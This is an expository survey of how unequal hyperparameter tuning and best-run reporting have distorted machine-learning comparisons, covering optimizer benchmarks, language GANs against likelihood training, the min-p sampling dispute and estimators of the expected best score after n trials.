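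Almost all large language models now use the Transformer, which the study did not include. Melis later returned to recurrent models in *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (2022), where an improved LSTM-type model with 24 million parameters reached 47.9 on Penn Treebank, compared with a published score of 54.5 for a Transformer of the same size. Melis warned that this comparison might not be fair, because the Transformer scores came from other papers and nobody had re-tuned those models by the same method. Published scores of this kind had misled people about the LSTM in 2017.

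Melis and colleagues offered no easy remedy, but they suggested designing models with fewer and less sensitive hyperparameters, or setting up "leagues" in which every method gets the same computing budget.

### Re-tuned baselines for Transformers

In recent years, research on optimizers, the rules for updating a model's weights from each batch of training data, has had the same problem. Most developers use AdamW, which scales the step for each weight separately, and many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains a language model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Ranganath (2026) surveys these papers in *Navigating LLM Valley* and notes that they differ in model size, data, batch size and tuning effort, so a gain could come from the optimizer or from how well the baseline was tuned.

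Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that some AdamW baselines were weak. Several papers had trained AdamW with a recipe taken from GPT-3. When the team tuned only the learning rate in that recipe, a 100-million-parameter model trained up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as many of those claimed for new optimizers.

They then tuned AdamW and ten competing optimizers. A Vizier-style search with 1,500 full trials would have taken too much compute, so they used coordinate descent. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, tried every value on its grid, and kept a new value only if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until they found no further improvement. In one example, AdamW's loss fell from 3.298 to 3.282 with a longer learning-rate warm-up, and to 3.263 with a smaller batch. The method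 can miss a good setting that requires changing two hyperparameters together.

After tuning small models in six set-ups, the researchers re-tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values changed with scale. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted the best settings from the trend in the smaller models. A full search for AdamW at that size found settings whose loss was within 0.003 of the loss with the predicted settings.

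To express a difference in loss as a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of training data $D$:

$$\hat L(D) = \alpha D^{-B} + \beta$$

If another optimizer reaches some loss with 10 billion tokens and the curve shows that AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

No optimizer achieved a speedup above about 1.4. The fastest were Muon, Soap and Kron, which transform the updates for a whole matrix of weights together. Their advantage was largest in the smallest models and fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, there was no longer an advantage in benchmark accuracy, which averaged 67.15 for AdamW and 66.98 for Muon. Soap's developers were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately, and their original claim was the closest to the measured speedup.

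Reusing one optimizer's settings for another was as misleading as using the borrowed settings on Wikitext-2. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but about 0.6 for Lion. The optimizers' ranking also depended on when they were compared, because their loss curves crossed while the learning rate was falling. Wen and colleagues therefore advise comparing only final checkpoints.

A baseline can be weak even after tuning, as happened with Sophia, an optimizer whose developers included three of the same researchers. They had tuned the learning rate of the baseline, AdamW, but their program did not fully shuffle the training data, which made a lower learning rate look best. With proper shuffling, Sophia gave no significant speedup over AdamW on models below 500 million parameters.

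The study stops at 1.2 billion parameters, and its forecast that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion is extrapolated from 16 runs. Some of the accepted changes may be noise, since the 0.003 threshold is below the seed-to-seed spread of 0.008 that Kim and colleagues measured, although their models were trained on far less data.

### Two thorough searches with different winners

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similar comparison at the same time and got a different ranking. They trained about 2,900 models in roughly 30,000 GPU hours. For models with 720 million parameters, the best optimizers were AdEMAMix and MARS, both variants of AdamW, rather than Muon or Soap.

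Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues tuned most extensively with batches of 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues never used batches below about 400,000. Small batches give noisier updates, and MARS and AdEMAMix reduce that noise by averaging. Wen and colleagues also found that learning rates of 0.004 to 0.008 worked best for larger models, while Semenov and colleagues had used 0.001 to 0.002 based on smaller models. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one side of the disagreement, and Wen and colleagues call their investigation initial. A team that picks an optimizer from either ranking should check that the ranking's batch size is close to its own.

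The size of the search budget can also change the result. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tested AdamW and Muon with 23 settings each on four small models, two for language and two for images. They then estimated how much worse a team would do by trying only a random subset of those settings. The table shows the expected shortfall against the best of the 23, measured by validation loss averaged over the run.

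| Settings tried | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

With a single untested setting, Muon loses almost twice as much as AdamW. Its measured advantage on the language models was only 3% to 4% with equal data, so a team with no tuning budget could easily do better with AdamW. These percentages depend on which 23 settings the researchers put in the pool.

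Their procedure also avoids reporting the score of a run that won the search by luck. They chose each optimizer's settings with one seed, retrained with five new seeds, and scored the results once on a test set they had not used before. Melis and colleagues had rerun their winning models as a check but still reported the scores of the original runs. Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 pairs of runs. But Muon's steps took much longer, and with equal training time AdamW was 3% to 7% ahead on language. Muon's developers and others have published faster versions, so that gap may not hold elsewhere.

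### Tuning every method, or none

Some researchers try to make comparisons fair by training every method with the same fixed settings. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for a 1.2-billion-parameter baseline and 19 modified versions of it. (The paper's count of 20 modifications includes the baseline.) They measured average accuracy on 12 benchmarks and estimated the noise from three baseline seeds, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

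Only two modifications passed a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each $p$-value by the number of tests. Softpick, which changes how the model weighs earlier words, gained 0.9 points. HybridNorm gained 0.7 points but failed to train at 3 billion parameters with all three seeds.

Even these two results are weaker than they look, because the calculation treats a standard deviation from three runs as exact. A test that allows for the uncertainty in that estimate gives HybridNorm's single run a $p$-value of about 0.11 before any correction. For Softpick, which had three runs, Zhao and colleagues report $p = 0.0053$ from such a test, which rises to 0.10 when multiplied by 19 as a correction.

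A shared training recipe can also hide a real gain. The learning rate was a standard one for the baseline, and a modified model may need a different one, just as Lion needed a different weight decay. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might have stabilized the models that failed at 3 billion parameters. Their results show that most of these changes do not help without re-tuning, but do not rule out gains with it.

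The study does support the warning about benchmarks that report only loss, such as Penn Treebank. One modification, Sigmoid Attention, had a validation loss only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its accuracy was 16 points lower.

Tuning each method separately takes more compute but is feasible even for fairly large models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares architectures of up to 8 billion parameters and trains each configuration at its two or three best learning rates. Its plain 8-billion-parameter Transformer scored 2.5 points above the baseline Nvidia reported for the same data and computing budget. Tuning may not explain the whole difference, since the two teams' software could also differ. Still, a new architecture that beat Nvidia's baseline by two points would have scored lower than this plain Transformer.

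## Language GANs: best runs against an under-tuned baseline

Melis and colleagues showed that an old model design could outperform newer ones with proper tuning. Something similar happened with likelihood training, the ordinary method of training a model to minimize its loss on human-written text. From 2016 on, a series of papers reported that generative adversarial networks (GANs) wrote better text than models trained this way. In 2018 two groups repeated the comparison more carefully, and the GANs' advantage disappeared.

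### Training a writer against a critic

A GAN consists of two networks trained in turns. The generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator mistakes for real, and the discriminator learns to estimate the probability that a sample is real. By 2016 GANs were producing realistic images. In text generation, researchers hoped they would fix exposure bias, because the generator trains on its own sentences and so is trained to continue them.

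Text posed a difficulty that images did not. The discriminator can show a generator how to change each pixel slightly, but there is no slightly different word. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, got around this with reinforcement learning. The generator writes a sentence, and the discriminator's probability that the sentence is real becomes the reward. The update makes words more likely in proportion to the reward they lead to:

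$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t Q_t\,\nabla \log G(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $G$ is the generator's probability for word $y_t$ and $Q_t$ is the expected reward after choosing it. Because the discriminator scores only complete sentences, the team had the generator finish each partial sentence several times and averaged the rewards. They trained the generator on likelihood before adding the adversarial stage.

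The SeqGAN paper used a synthetic test to get an exact score. An LSTM with random weights, called the oracle, generated 10,000 training sequences. Each trained model then generated 100,000 sequences, and its score was the average negative log-probability the oracle assigned to them, so lower is better. The likelihood-trained model scored 9.04 and SeqGAN 8.74, with a $p$-value below one in a million. But the significance test compared scores of generated sequences, not of repeated training runs, so it could show only that these two trained models differed.

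Several more GANs followed, among them RankGAN, LeakGAN and MaliGAN, and most of their developers adopted the same kind of evaluation.

### Best runs and typical runs

Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, objected that the latest papers reported only the score of the single best run. They built eight GAN variants from the main ideas in published models and compared them with an ordinary language model. They ran 100 random hyperparameter trials for each model, then retrained it seven times with its best setting and reported the mean and standard deviation. They found that the best result in a search usually came with a lucky seed and that the GANs were much less stable than the language model.

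To choose the best trial they used a Fréchet distance. A separate network turns every sentence into a vector, and the distance compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the vectors for real ($r$) and generated ($g$) sentences:

$$\text{FD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

It grows when the sentences are bad and also when they are too alike. Two other scores separate these faults. The language-model score measures quality by how improbable the generated sentences are under a language model trained on real text. The reverse score measures both quality and variety by how badly a language model trained on the generated sentences predicts real ones. Lower is better for all three. People also rated the sentences from 1 to 5, and gave real sentences 4.27.

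| Model | Fréchet distance | Language-model score | Reverse score | Human rating | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 0.273 ± 0.001 | 28.7 | 80.3 | 3.37 | 0.204 |
| SeqGAN, one reward per sentence | 0.316 ± 0.005 | 27.1 | 94.6 | 3.49 | 0.225 |
| SeqGAN, rewards from completed sentences | 0.348 ± 0.006 | 61.7 | 106.6 | 2.78 | 0.213 |
| SeqGAN, reward at every step | 0.364 ± 0.010 | 37.5 | 80.7 | 3.27 | 0.192 |
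| LeakGAN, mixed | 0.352 ± 0.008 | 35.9 | 99.5 | 3.22 | 0.210 |
| LeakGAN, no leak | 0.385 ± 0.020 | 34.9 | 87.4 | 3.35 | 0.193 |
| LeakGAN, leak | 0.400 ± 0.009 | 67.9 | 114.3 | 2.47 | 0.219 |
| Convolution–LSTM GAN | 1.464 ± 0.087 | 221 | 2,273 | 1.40 | 0.197 |

(The LeakGAN variants differ in whether the generator can see the discriminator's internal state. The table omits an eighth GAN, which did worse still on most measures.)

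The language model had the lowest Fréchet distance and the lowest reverse score. The simplest SeqGAN had a better language-model score and human rating, so it apparently wrote slightly better sentences with less variety. Its lead in the human rating is probably noise, because the rating varied by ±0.22. The paper concludes that properly tuned language models beat every GAN, but the table supports the more cautious statement in the paper's discussion of it, that neither the language model nor the simplest SeqGAN was convincingly better.

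BLEU would have been a misleading basis for choosing between these models. The convolution–LSTM GAN scored within 0.007 of the language model on BLEU-4, but it produced sentences such as "a little girl is wearing dogss".

The standard deviations also show how reporting best runs distorts a ranking. Suppose each GAN's developers had trained their chosen setting 100 times and published the lowest Fréchet distance. That score would be about 2.5 standard deviations below the average. The four mid-ranked GANs, which average 0.348 to 0.385, would then all have published about 0.33 to 0.34. Of these four, the "no leak" LeakGAN would improve the most, by 0.05, because its scores vary the most. But none of the GANs would have caught up with the language model, so lucky seeds cannot fully explain the earlier enthusiasm.

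The search itself gave stronger evidence against adversarial training. It included the generator's learning rate after the likelihood stage, and the lowest rate tried gave the best Fréchet distance. Semeniuta and colleagues point out that this amounts to not doing the GAN training. However, they tested simplified versions of the published models and acknowledged that their search might have missed a GAN that worked.

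### The temperature of the baseline

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, found a more basic flaw. Earlier comparisons had left the likelihood model at its default sampling temperature of 1.0. If $o_w$ is the network's raw score for word $w$, the model draws the next word with probability

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{o_w/\alpha}}{\sum_v e^{o_v/\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the temperature. A lower $\alpha$ concentrates the probability on the likeliest words. Changing it requires no training, so it is about the cheapest hyperparameter there is. On news text, sentences at 1.0 were grammatical but often made little sense as a whole. At 0.7 they were good and still varied. At 0 the model wrote the same sentence about a company's share price every time.

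On SeqGAN's synthetic test, temperature mattered far more than the training method:

| Model | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 6.91 |
| Likelihood, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The adversarial scores come from their developers' papers, so small gaps between rows mean little. The likelihood baseline scored 9.04 in the SeqGAN paper and 9.40 here, a difference larger than SeqGAN's original gain of 0.30. Lowering the temperature to 0.4 improved the baseline's score by 3.9.

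This does not make the model at 0.001 the best text generator in the table. The oracle score measures only how probable each sequence is, so a model near temperature zero gets an excellent score by repeating one probable sequence 100,000 times. BLEU against a large collection of reference sentences has the same flaw, since one good sentence repeated many times gets a perfect score.

### Curves of quality against diversity

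Reporting diversity as well as quality helps, but it often leaves the comparison undecided, because one model has better sentences and the other more variety. Caccia and colleagues therefore generated text from each model at a range of temperatures and plotted a curve of quality against diversity for each. A model whose curve is better throughout is the better choice at any level of diversity, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on the use.

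Some results on news sentences show why single points are not enough. Self-BLEU scores each generated sentence against the model's other sentences, so a lower value means more variety.

| Text | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real sentences | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The likelihood model beats LeakGAN on both quality and variety. SeqGAN is more varied than the likelihood model at this temperature but much worse on quality, so these two points don't show which model is better. Over the whole range of temperatures, the likelihood model had a better curve than every GAN trained with reinforcement learning. It also had a better curve than FM-GAN, which avoids reinforcement learning, even though FM-GAN's developers supplied their best model. Cooperative training, which also avoids reinforcement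 learning, matched likelihood on the synthetic test but did worse on real text.

BLEU is a doubtful measure of quality here, since the likelihood model scores higher than real sentences. When Caccia and colleagues matched its BLEU to that of real text, its sentences made little sense, and they were consistently good only when BLEU-5 was twice that of real text. But the likelihood model also ranked above the GANs on the language-model and reverse scores.

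Caccia and colleagues found that the likelihood model beat the GAN even though the GAN had a larger search budget, which strengthens the result. Writing and tuning every published GAN would have taken too much computing, and most of the official programs tended to collapse into repeating a few outputs. They therefore built one GAN with the improvements from several papers as options, and ran 300 trials over the combinations, compared with one-sixth as many for the likelihood model. The GAN was a serious competitor, since it beat the official SeqGAN and LeakGAN programs. As in the study by Semeniuta and colleagues, the best GAN settings had the smallest learning rates and a lot of likelihood training beforehand.

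Caccia and colleagues also offered an explanation for the earlier gains. In one generator they tracked through training, entropy (the spread of its probabilities over possible words) dropped sharply as soon as the adversarial stage began. Adversarial training therefore acts partly like a lower temperature, which improves scores that measure only quality. If exposure bias were the main problem, likelihood training should have been weakest on long texts, but it still outperformed the GANs on them. They concluded that the difficulties of training GANs on text hurt results more than exposure bias did.

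Temperature is an imperfect way to draw these curves because it changes each word choice separately, not the probability of whole sentences. Beam search with sampling and discarding the model's less probable sentences gave slightly better trade-offs, but took more computing or allowed only coarse steps. The likelihood model beat the GAN with these methods too. Researchers disputed sampling settings again in 2025, over a method called min-p.

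### A GAN trained from scratch

Both 2018 studies found that the best GANs stayed close to the likelihood-trained models they started from. At DeepMind, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues suspected that this pretraining was holding GANs back, and they trained one without it in *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (2019). Semeniuta and colleagues had reported that most GANs trained this way barely did better than random. The new model, ScratchGAN, used a discriminator that gave a reward for every word, batches of 512 or more sentences to reduce noise in the updates, and strong regularization to keep the discriminator from memorizing the training data.

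ScratchGAN narrowed the gap between GANs and likelihood-trained models considerably. It scored slightly better than a likelihood-trained LSTM on a Fréchet distance, and came much closer to it on BLEU than earlier GANs had. Its perplexity was still far worse, at 154 against the LSTM's 42, though perplexity favors a model trained to minimize it. The LSTM's samples were also more diverse, as measured by the reverse scores. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues described the result as a trade-off, with slightly better consistency across a whole sentence and worse consistency from word to word.

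"Training Language GANs from Scratch" handled seeds clearly better than earlier work. It repeated ScratchGAN's best setting 50 times, and no run diverged or collapsed. The Fréchet Embedding Distance averaged 0.018, with a standard deviation of 0.0008. However, the paper compared ScratchGAN with an earlier GAN using a distance of 0.015, which is several standard deviations better than that average and so looks like the best run of a search. Using the average instead would make no difference against the earlier GAN's 0.084, but it could matter for the comparison with the likelihood model, where ScratchGAN's lead was slight.

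Checkpoint selection also favored ScratchGAN in that comparison. The team saved ScratchGAN every 1,000 steps for at least 100,000 steps, kept the checkpoint with the best Fréchet distance on validation data, and reported distances to that same data. They chose the likelihood model by its validation perplexity, not by the Fréchet distance used in the comparison. They also searched over ten hyperparameters for ScratchGAN but only three for the likelihood model. "Comparable" is a fair description of the outcome, but ScratchGAN's small lead on the Fréchet distance is not good evidence that adversarial training is better.

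### Discriminators and curves since 2023

A few researchers kept working on text GANs, and *Improved Training of Mixture-of-Experts Language GANs* (2023) reported BLEU gains over likelihood training. The common view by 2026 is that text GANs are unstable and that likelihood training can beat them on the trade-off between quality and diversity. *RADAR* (2026), a paper on detecting fake news, takes this view from Caccia and colleagues.

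Discriminators have also been used to fine-tune models that already write well. Developers often train a small "student" model to imitate a large commercial model when they can see its text but not its probabilities. The usual method is likelihood training on the large model's answers. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) added a discriminator that learns to score the large model's answers above the student's, and used its score as a reward for the student. They searched the same range of learning rates for both methods. A student with 7 billion parameters scored 50.2 on average over four test sets, against 48.6 with the usual method. GPT-4o judged the answers, and a score of 50 means it rated them level with its own.

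They reported the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score and an acceptable answer length, and didn't mention using separate validation questions to choose it. The new method's answers were also longer, at 414 tokens against 320 on the main test, and model judges tend to favor longer answers. Human raters preferred its answers too, so the gain is less likely to come only from the judge's bias. The method still uses likelihood training, and without an initial epoch of it, the student's score on the main test fell from 50.8 to 49.7.

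Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues at Meta retrained the adversarial method with three seeds and used three other models as judges in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Its average lead over the ordinary method was 0.1, 0.5 and 1.9 points for one student, depending on the judge, and 1.1, 1.7 and 2.4 for another. The gain remained but was sometimes too small to matter. The paper uses the adversarial method as the baseline for a new variant, which shows the discriminator some of the student's older answers. The variant added another 1.0 to 2.0 points. The paper describes repeated seeds only for the adversarial method and the variant. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues had tried training against past versions in 2019 and gained nothing.

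Other papers question whether the method's gains justify the extra memory and computation. *SODA* (2026) notes that it needs memory for a second network and that the student must write several answers per question at every step. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the method produced smaller gains than other ways of learning from the student's own answers, possibly because the discriminator told the two models apart so easily that its scores stopped distinguishing good answers from bad.

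The curves of quality against diversity have lasted better than the GANs. Researchers now need them for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in repeated steps instead of writing it word by word. A usual score for these models is generative perplexity, the perplexity of their text under a reference model such as GPT-2 Large. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, show that it mixes two quantities:

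$$\text{generative perplexity} = e^{\,\text{KL} + H}$$

KL measures how far the model's distribution is from the reference model's, and $H$ is the entropy of the model's text. If KL stays the same and the entropy falls by 0.2, perplexity improves by 18% although the model is no closer to the reference. In *CANDI* (2025), small temperature changes between 0.875 and 1.0 changed the ranking of diffusion models, even though their text all had a normal amount of variety. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) keeps the temperature at 1.0 for its main comparisons but adds the curves. Two competing models, even at their best temperatures, did no better than the one it proposes.

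## Min-p sampling: comparing methods at equal numbers of tried settings

The language GANs no longer outperformed the baseline once researchers tuned its temperature. A similar dispute arose in 2025 over min-p, a rule for choosing the next token. Its developers reported that it produced better text than other rules. Critics replied that, when they tried the same number of settings for each rule, the rules performed about equally well.

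### How top-p and min-p discard unlikely tokens

A language model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, including thousands that would make no sense. Their combined probability can reach several percent, so sampling from the full distribution occasionally picks one and ruins the sentence. Truncation rules discard the unlikely tokens before each draw and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

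Top-p, which the reasoning models also used, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches $p$. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p, which compares each token with the most probable one. It keeps every token $v$ for which

$$P(v) \ge p_{\text{base}} \cdot p_{\max}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the top token and $p_{\text{base}}$ is a setting, usually 0.05 or 0.1. The table applies both rules to a model that is sure of the next token and to one that is not.

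| Token probabilities (%) | Top-p at 0.9 keeps | Min-p at 0.1 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 7, 3, 2, 1, then many tiny ones | 3 tokens (80 + 7 + 3 = 90) | 1 token (threshold 8%) |
| 20, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 7, 5, 3, 2 | 7 tokens (they add up to 90) | 10 tokens (threshold 2%) |

Nguyen and colleagues designed min-p for high temperatures, which make text more varied but also more likely to turn into nonsense. In one of their examples, a model completes a sentence saying that rainbows come from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The probability of "light" is 98.3% at a temperature of 1 but only 34.4% at a temperature of 3. At the higher temperature, top-p at 0.9 keeps so many other tokens that the model writes something other than "light" more than 60% of the time, while min-p at 0.1 keeps only "light" (80.9% after rescaling) and "sunlight" (19.1%).

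At any given temperature, min-p leaves fewer tokens to choose from than free sampling does, so it can make text more varied only by making a higher temperature usable.

### The claimed gains

The paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, which selected it for a talk. Its main table covers Mistral 7B on GSM8K and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. These are the accuracies in percent, with standard errors of 1 to 1.5 points.

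| Temperature | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Min-p clearly loses less accuracy as the temperature rises. But the GPQA columns are weak evidence of reasoning, because a model that guesses among the four options scores 25%. Min-p's 24.6% at a temperature of 3 probably means only that the model still produced a readable answer. Top-p had the highest GSM8K score in the table.

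The developers also reported that GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, and human readers preferred min-p's creative writing.

### The critics' sweep

In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined each line of evidence for min-p. The work began when a doctoral student spent three months trying to improve on min-p and concluded that selective reporting could make any sampling method look best.

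A new sweep on GSM8K covered nine models at two stages of training and four sampling rules: temperature alone, top-k (which keeps the $k$ most probable tokens), top-p and min-p. It used 31 temperatures, six values of each rule's own setting and three evaluation seeds, and took about 6,000 GPU-hours.

They then simulated searches of different sizes. After averaging each setting's score over the three seeds, they drew $N$ settings of a rule at random and kept the best score. They repeated the draw 150 times for each $N$ from 1 to 100 and averaged the best scores. Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports that the choice of rule made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and that top-p did better for the other three.

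Min-p's developers objected that the prompt format, which the critics had copied from the developers' own notebook, was meant only for Llama models. The critics repeated the sweep with the standard format and got nearly the same results, except that min-p scored higher for two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models.

The sweep is good evidence that min-p does not raise the best accuracy a team can reach on grade-school mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about min-p's main purpose, producing varied text such as stories at high temperatures like 1.5. Many of the models scored highest at low temperatures, where little probability is left to truncate and the truncation rules behave alike.

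### The judge's scores and the human ratings

The creative-writing results reflect unequal tuning. The revised min-p paper lists 17 results for min-p, nine for top-p and two for temperature alone. The highest win rate was 56.5% (95% interval ±3.7 points), for min-p at a temperature of 1.5. The list also includes a repeat of that setting with another evaluation seed, which scored 52.9%. The best top-p setting scored 51.3%, so using the repeat cuts min-p's lead from about 5 points to 1.6.

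Schaeffer and colleagues also found that at a temperature of 1 the paper had reported the higher of two scores for min-p (52.01 instead of 50.14) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07 instead of 50.43). Both discrepancies favored min-p, but they hardly affect the conclusion because all four scores lie well within one another's error bars.

In the human study, 54 people rated sets of three stories from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. The developers also collected ratings for temperature alone, which made up a third of the data, but left them out of the submitted paper. They pooled all conditions into one significance test, including some with top-p at 0.1. That setting usually leaves only one or two tokens to choose from, so the three stories were very similar and scored about 2 for diversity. Including these conditions made top-p look worse overall.

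The critics instead tested the high-diversity conditions separately, comparing min-p with two other sampling rules on two ratings at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better at the 5% level in five of the 12 comparisons, but in only one after a Bonferroni correction.

The critics are right that this doesn't support a claim of consistent superiority, though the data lean slightly towards min-p. In those conditions it had the highest average for both ratings at all three temperatures, ahead of the next-best rule by 0.06 to 0.46 points. Such leads could easily come from which stories the model happened to write. Temperature alone has no diversity setting, so it was the same in both conditions, yet at a temperature of 1 it received 7.08 for diversity in one and 7.66 in the other. More readers would not remove that luck, because they would all rate the same three stories.

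### The developers' reply

Nguyen and colleagues replied mainly by revising their paper. They added the missing ratings and changed top-p's win rate to the higher figure. They also withdrew a claim that 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p, explaining that their search had returned many false positives.

Min-p's developers defended comparisons at fixed temperatures, arguing that users commonly pick a temperature and keep it. They also pointed to a test with equal tuning. For Mistral 7B on GSM8K, they tried 20 combinations of settings for each of top-p and min-p, and measured both accuracy and the diversity of the correct answers. Min-p gave better trade-offs between the two. This is their best answer to the tuning objection, but it covers only one model, and the top-p results clustered together, so the 20 top-p settings may have covered a narrower range.

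The developers write that a second human study reinforced their findings, but the critics read the same data as showing no advantage over the baselines. The revised paper still concludes that min-p is better in both quality and diversity.

In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) gives the critics' side of what followed, including several rejections of their paper. The post states that min-p does not improve diversity, which goes further than the evidence. The more careful 2025 paper found the original claims unsupported and added that more research would be needed to establish that all the rules perform about the same.

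### The expected best score after n trials

The critics' simulated searches follow an idea from *Show Your Work*, by Jesse Dodge and colleagues. Suppose a team has tried many settings of a method at random. From those scores it can estimate the best score that a team with only $n$ trials should expect. Let $F(v)$ be the share of observed scores at or below $v$, and $F(v^-)$ the share strictly below it. The estimate is

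$$\hat E_n = \sum_v v\,\left[F(v)^n - F(v^-)^n\right]$$

The best of $n$ independent trials scores at most $v$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $F(v)^n$. The bracket is therefore the probability that the best score is exactly $v$.

With scores of 60, 62 and 66, the shares are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. For $n = 2$ their squares are 1/9, 4/9 and 9/9, so the brackets are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, and

$$\hat E_2 = \frac{1 \cdot 60 + 3 \cdot 62 + 5 \cdot 66}{9} = 64.0$$

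Plotting the estimate against $n$ gives a curve for each method, and two curves can cross. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each for logistic regression (a simple classifier) and a convolutional neural network, both classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the better expected score for up to ten trials, and the neural network did better with more.

The same thing happens with min-p's own published scores. Suppose a user picks $n$ of the five temperatures in the GSM8K columns at random and keeps the best. Averaging over all possible picks gives these expected accuracies:

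| Temperatures tried | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 | 18.1 |
| 2 | 22.9 | 27.6 |
| 3 | 30.0 | 32.2 |
| 4 | 34.4 | 34.3 |
| 5 | 36.1 | 35.2 |

In this table, min-p is well ahead of top-p for a user who tries one or two temperatures, and the two are level for a user who tries four or five. Much of the dispute comes from this difference. The table supports both the developers' point that min-p tolerates temperatures that ruin top-p and the critics' point that the best scores are about the same.

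### Why the formula comes out too low

Three scores form three pairs of different trials. The best scores in those pairs are 62, 66 and 66, which average 64.67. The formula gives 64.0 because it also counts pairs in which the same trial appears twice. Its nine ordered pairs include 60 with 60, 62 with 62 and 66 with 66. A real second trial would be a new one, which could score higher.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that for two or more trials the formula's estimate is too low on average, unless all scores are the same. The paper proposes averaging over all subsets of $n$ different trials, which removes this bias.

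| Trials $n$ | Formula | Average over all subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.67 | 62.67 |
| 2 | 64.00 | 64.67 |
| 3 | 64.74 | 66.00 |

The bias does not cancel when two methods are compared, because it depends on how widely each method's scores vary. For $n = 2$ and $B$ observed scores, the shortfall is $1/B$ of what the second trial adds. In the example, $B = 3$ and the second trial adds 2 points, so the shortfall is 0.67 points. The bias therefore underestimates a method most when it is hard to tune but performs well once tuned.

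Tang and colleagues showed such a case in a simulation where they knew the true curves. They modelled the document-classification scores of an LSTM and a simpler network. The LSTM was harder to tune but better with a large budget. With 25 observed scores, the formula on average wrongly put the simpler network ahead for budgets of 20 to 25 trials. They also resampled the observed scores to make confidence intervals. With 50 scores, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by $n = 20$.

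However, an unbiased estimate can be less accurate than a biased one. At $n = 3$, the subset average is the highest of the three observed scores, so one lucky trial can determine it. If the scores come from a normal distribution, the formula is on average 0.28 standard deviations too low, but its root-mean-square error is 0.71 standard deviations, compared with 0.75 for the subset average. The choice matters little when $n$ is much smaller than the number of observed scores. Near the right-hand end of a curve, both estimates depend on very few trials.

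### Tuning on the benchmark itself

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, used a simulated best-of-N search to study a different change to generation. A model normally receives only the token it has just drawn as its next input. Their method, Mixture of Inputs, feeds it a blend of the vectors that represent all tokens, with weights

$$w_i = \frac{H\,p_i + (\beta + 1 - H)\,y_i}{\beta + 1}$$

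Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $y_i$ is 1 for the drawn token and 0 for the others, and $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The new setting $\beta$ sets the full distribution's share of the blend. At $H = 0.2$ that share is 16% for $\beta = 1/4$ and about 2% for $\beta = 8$.

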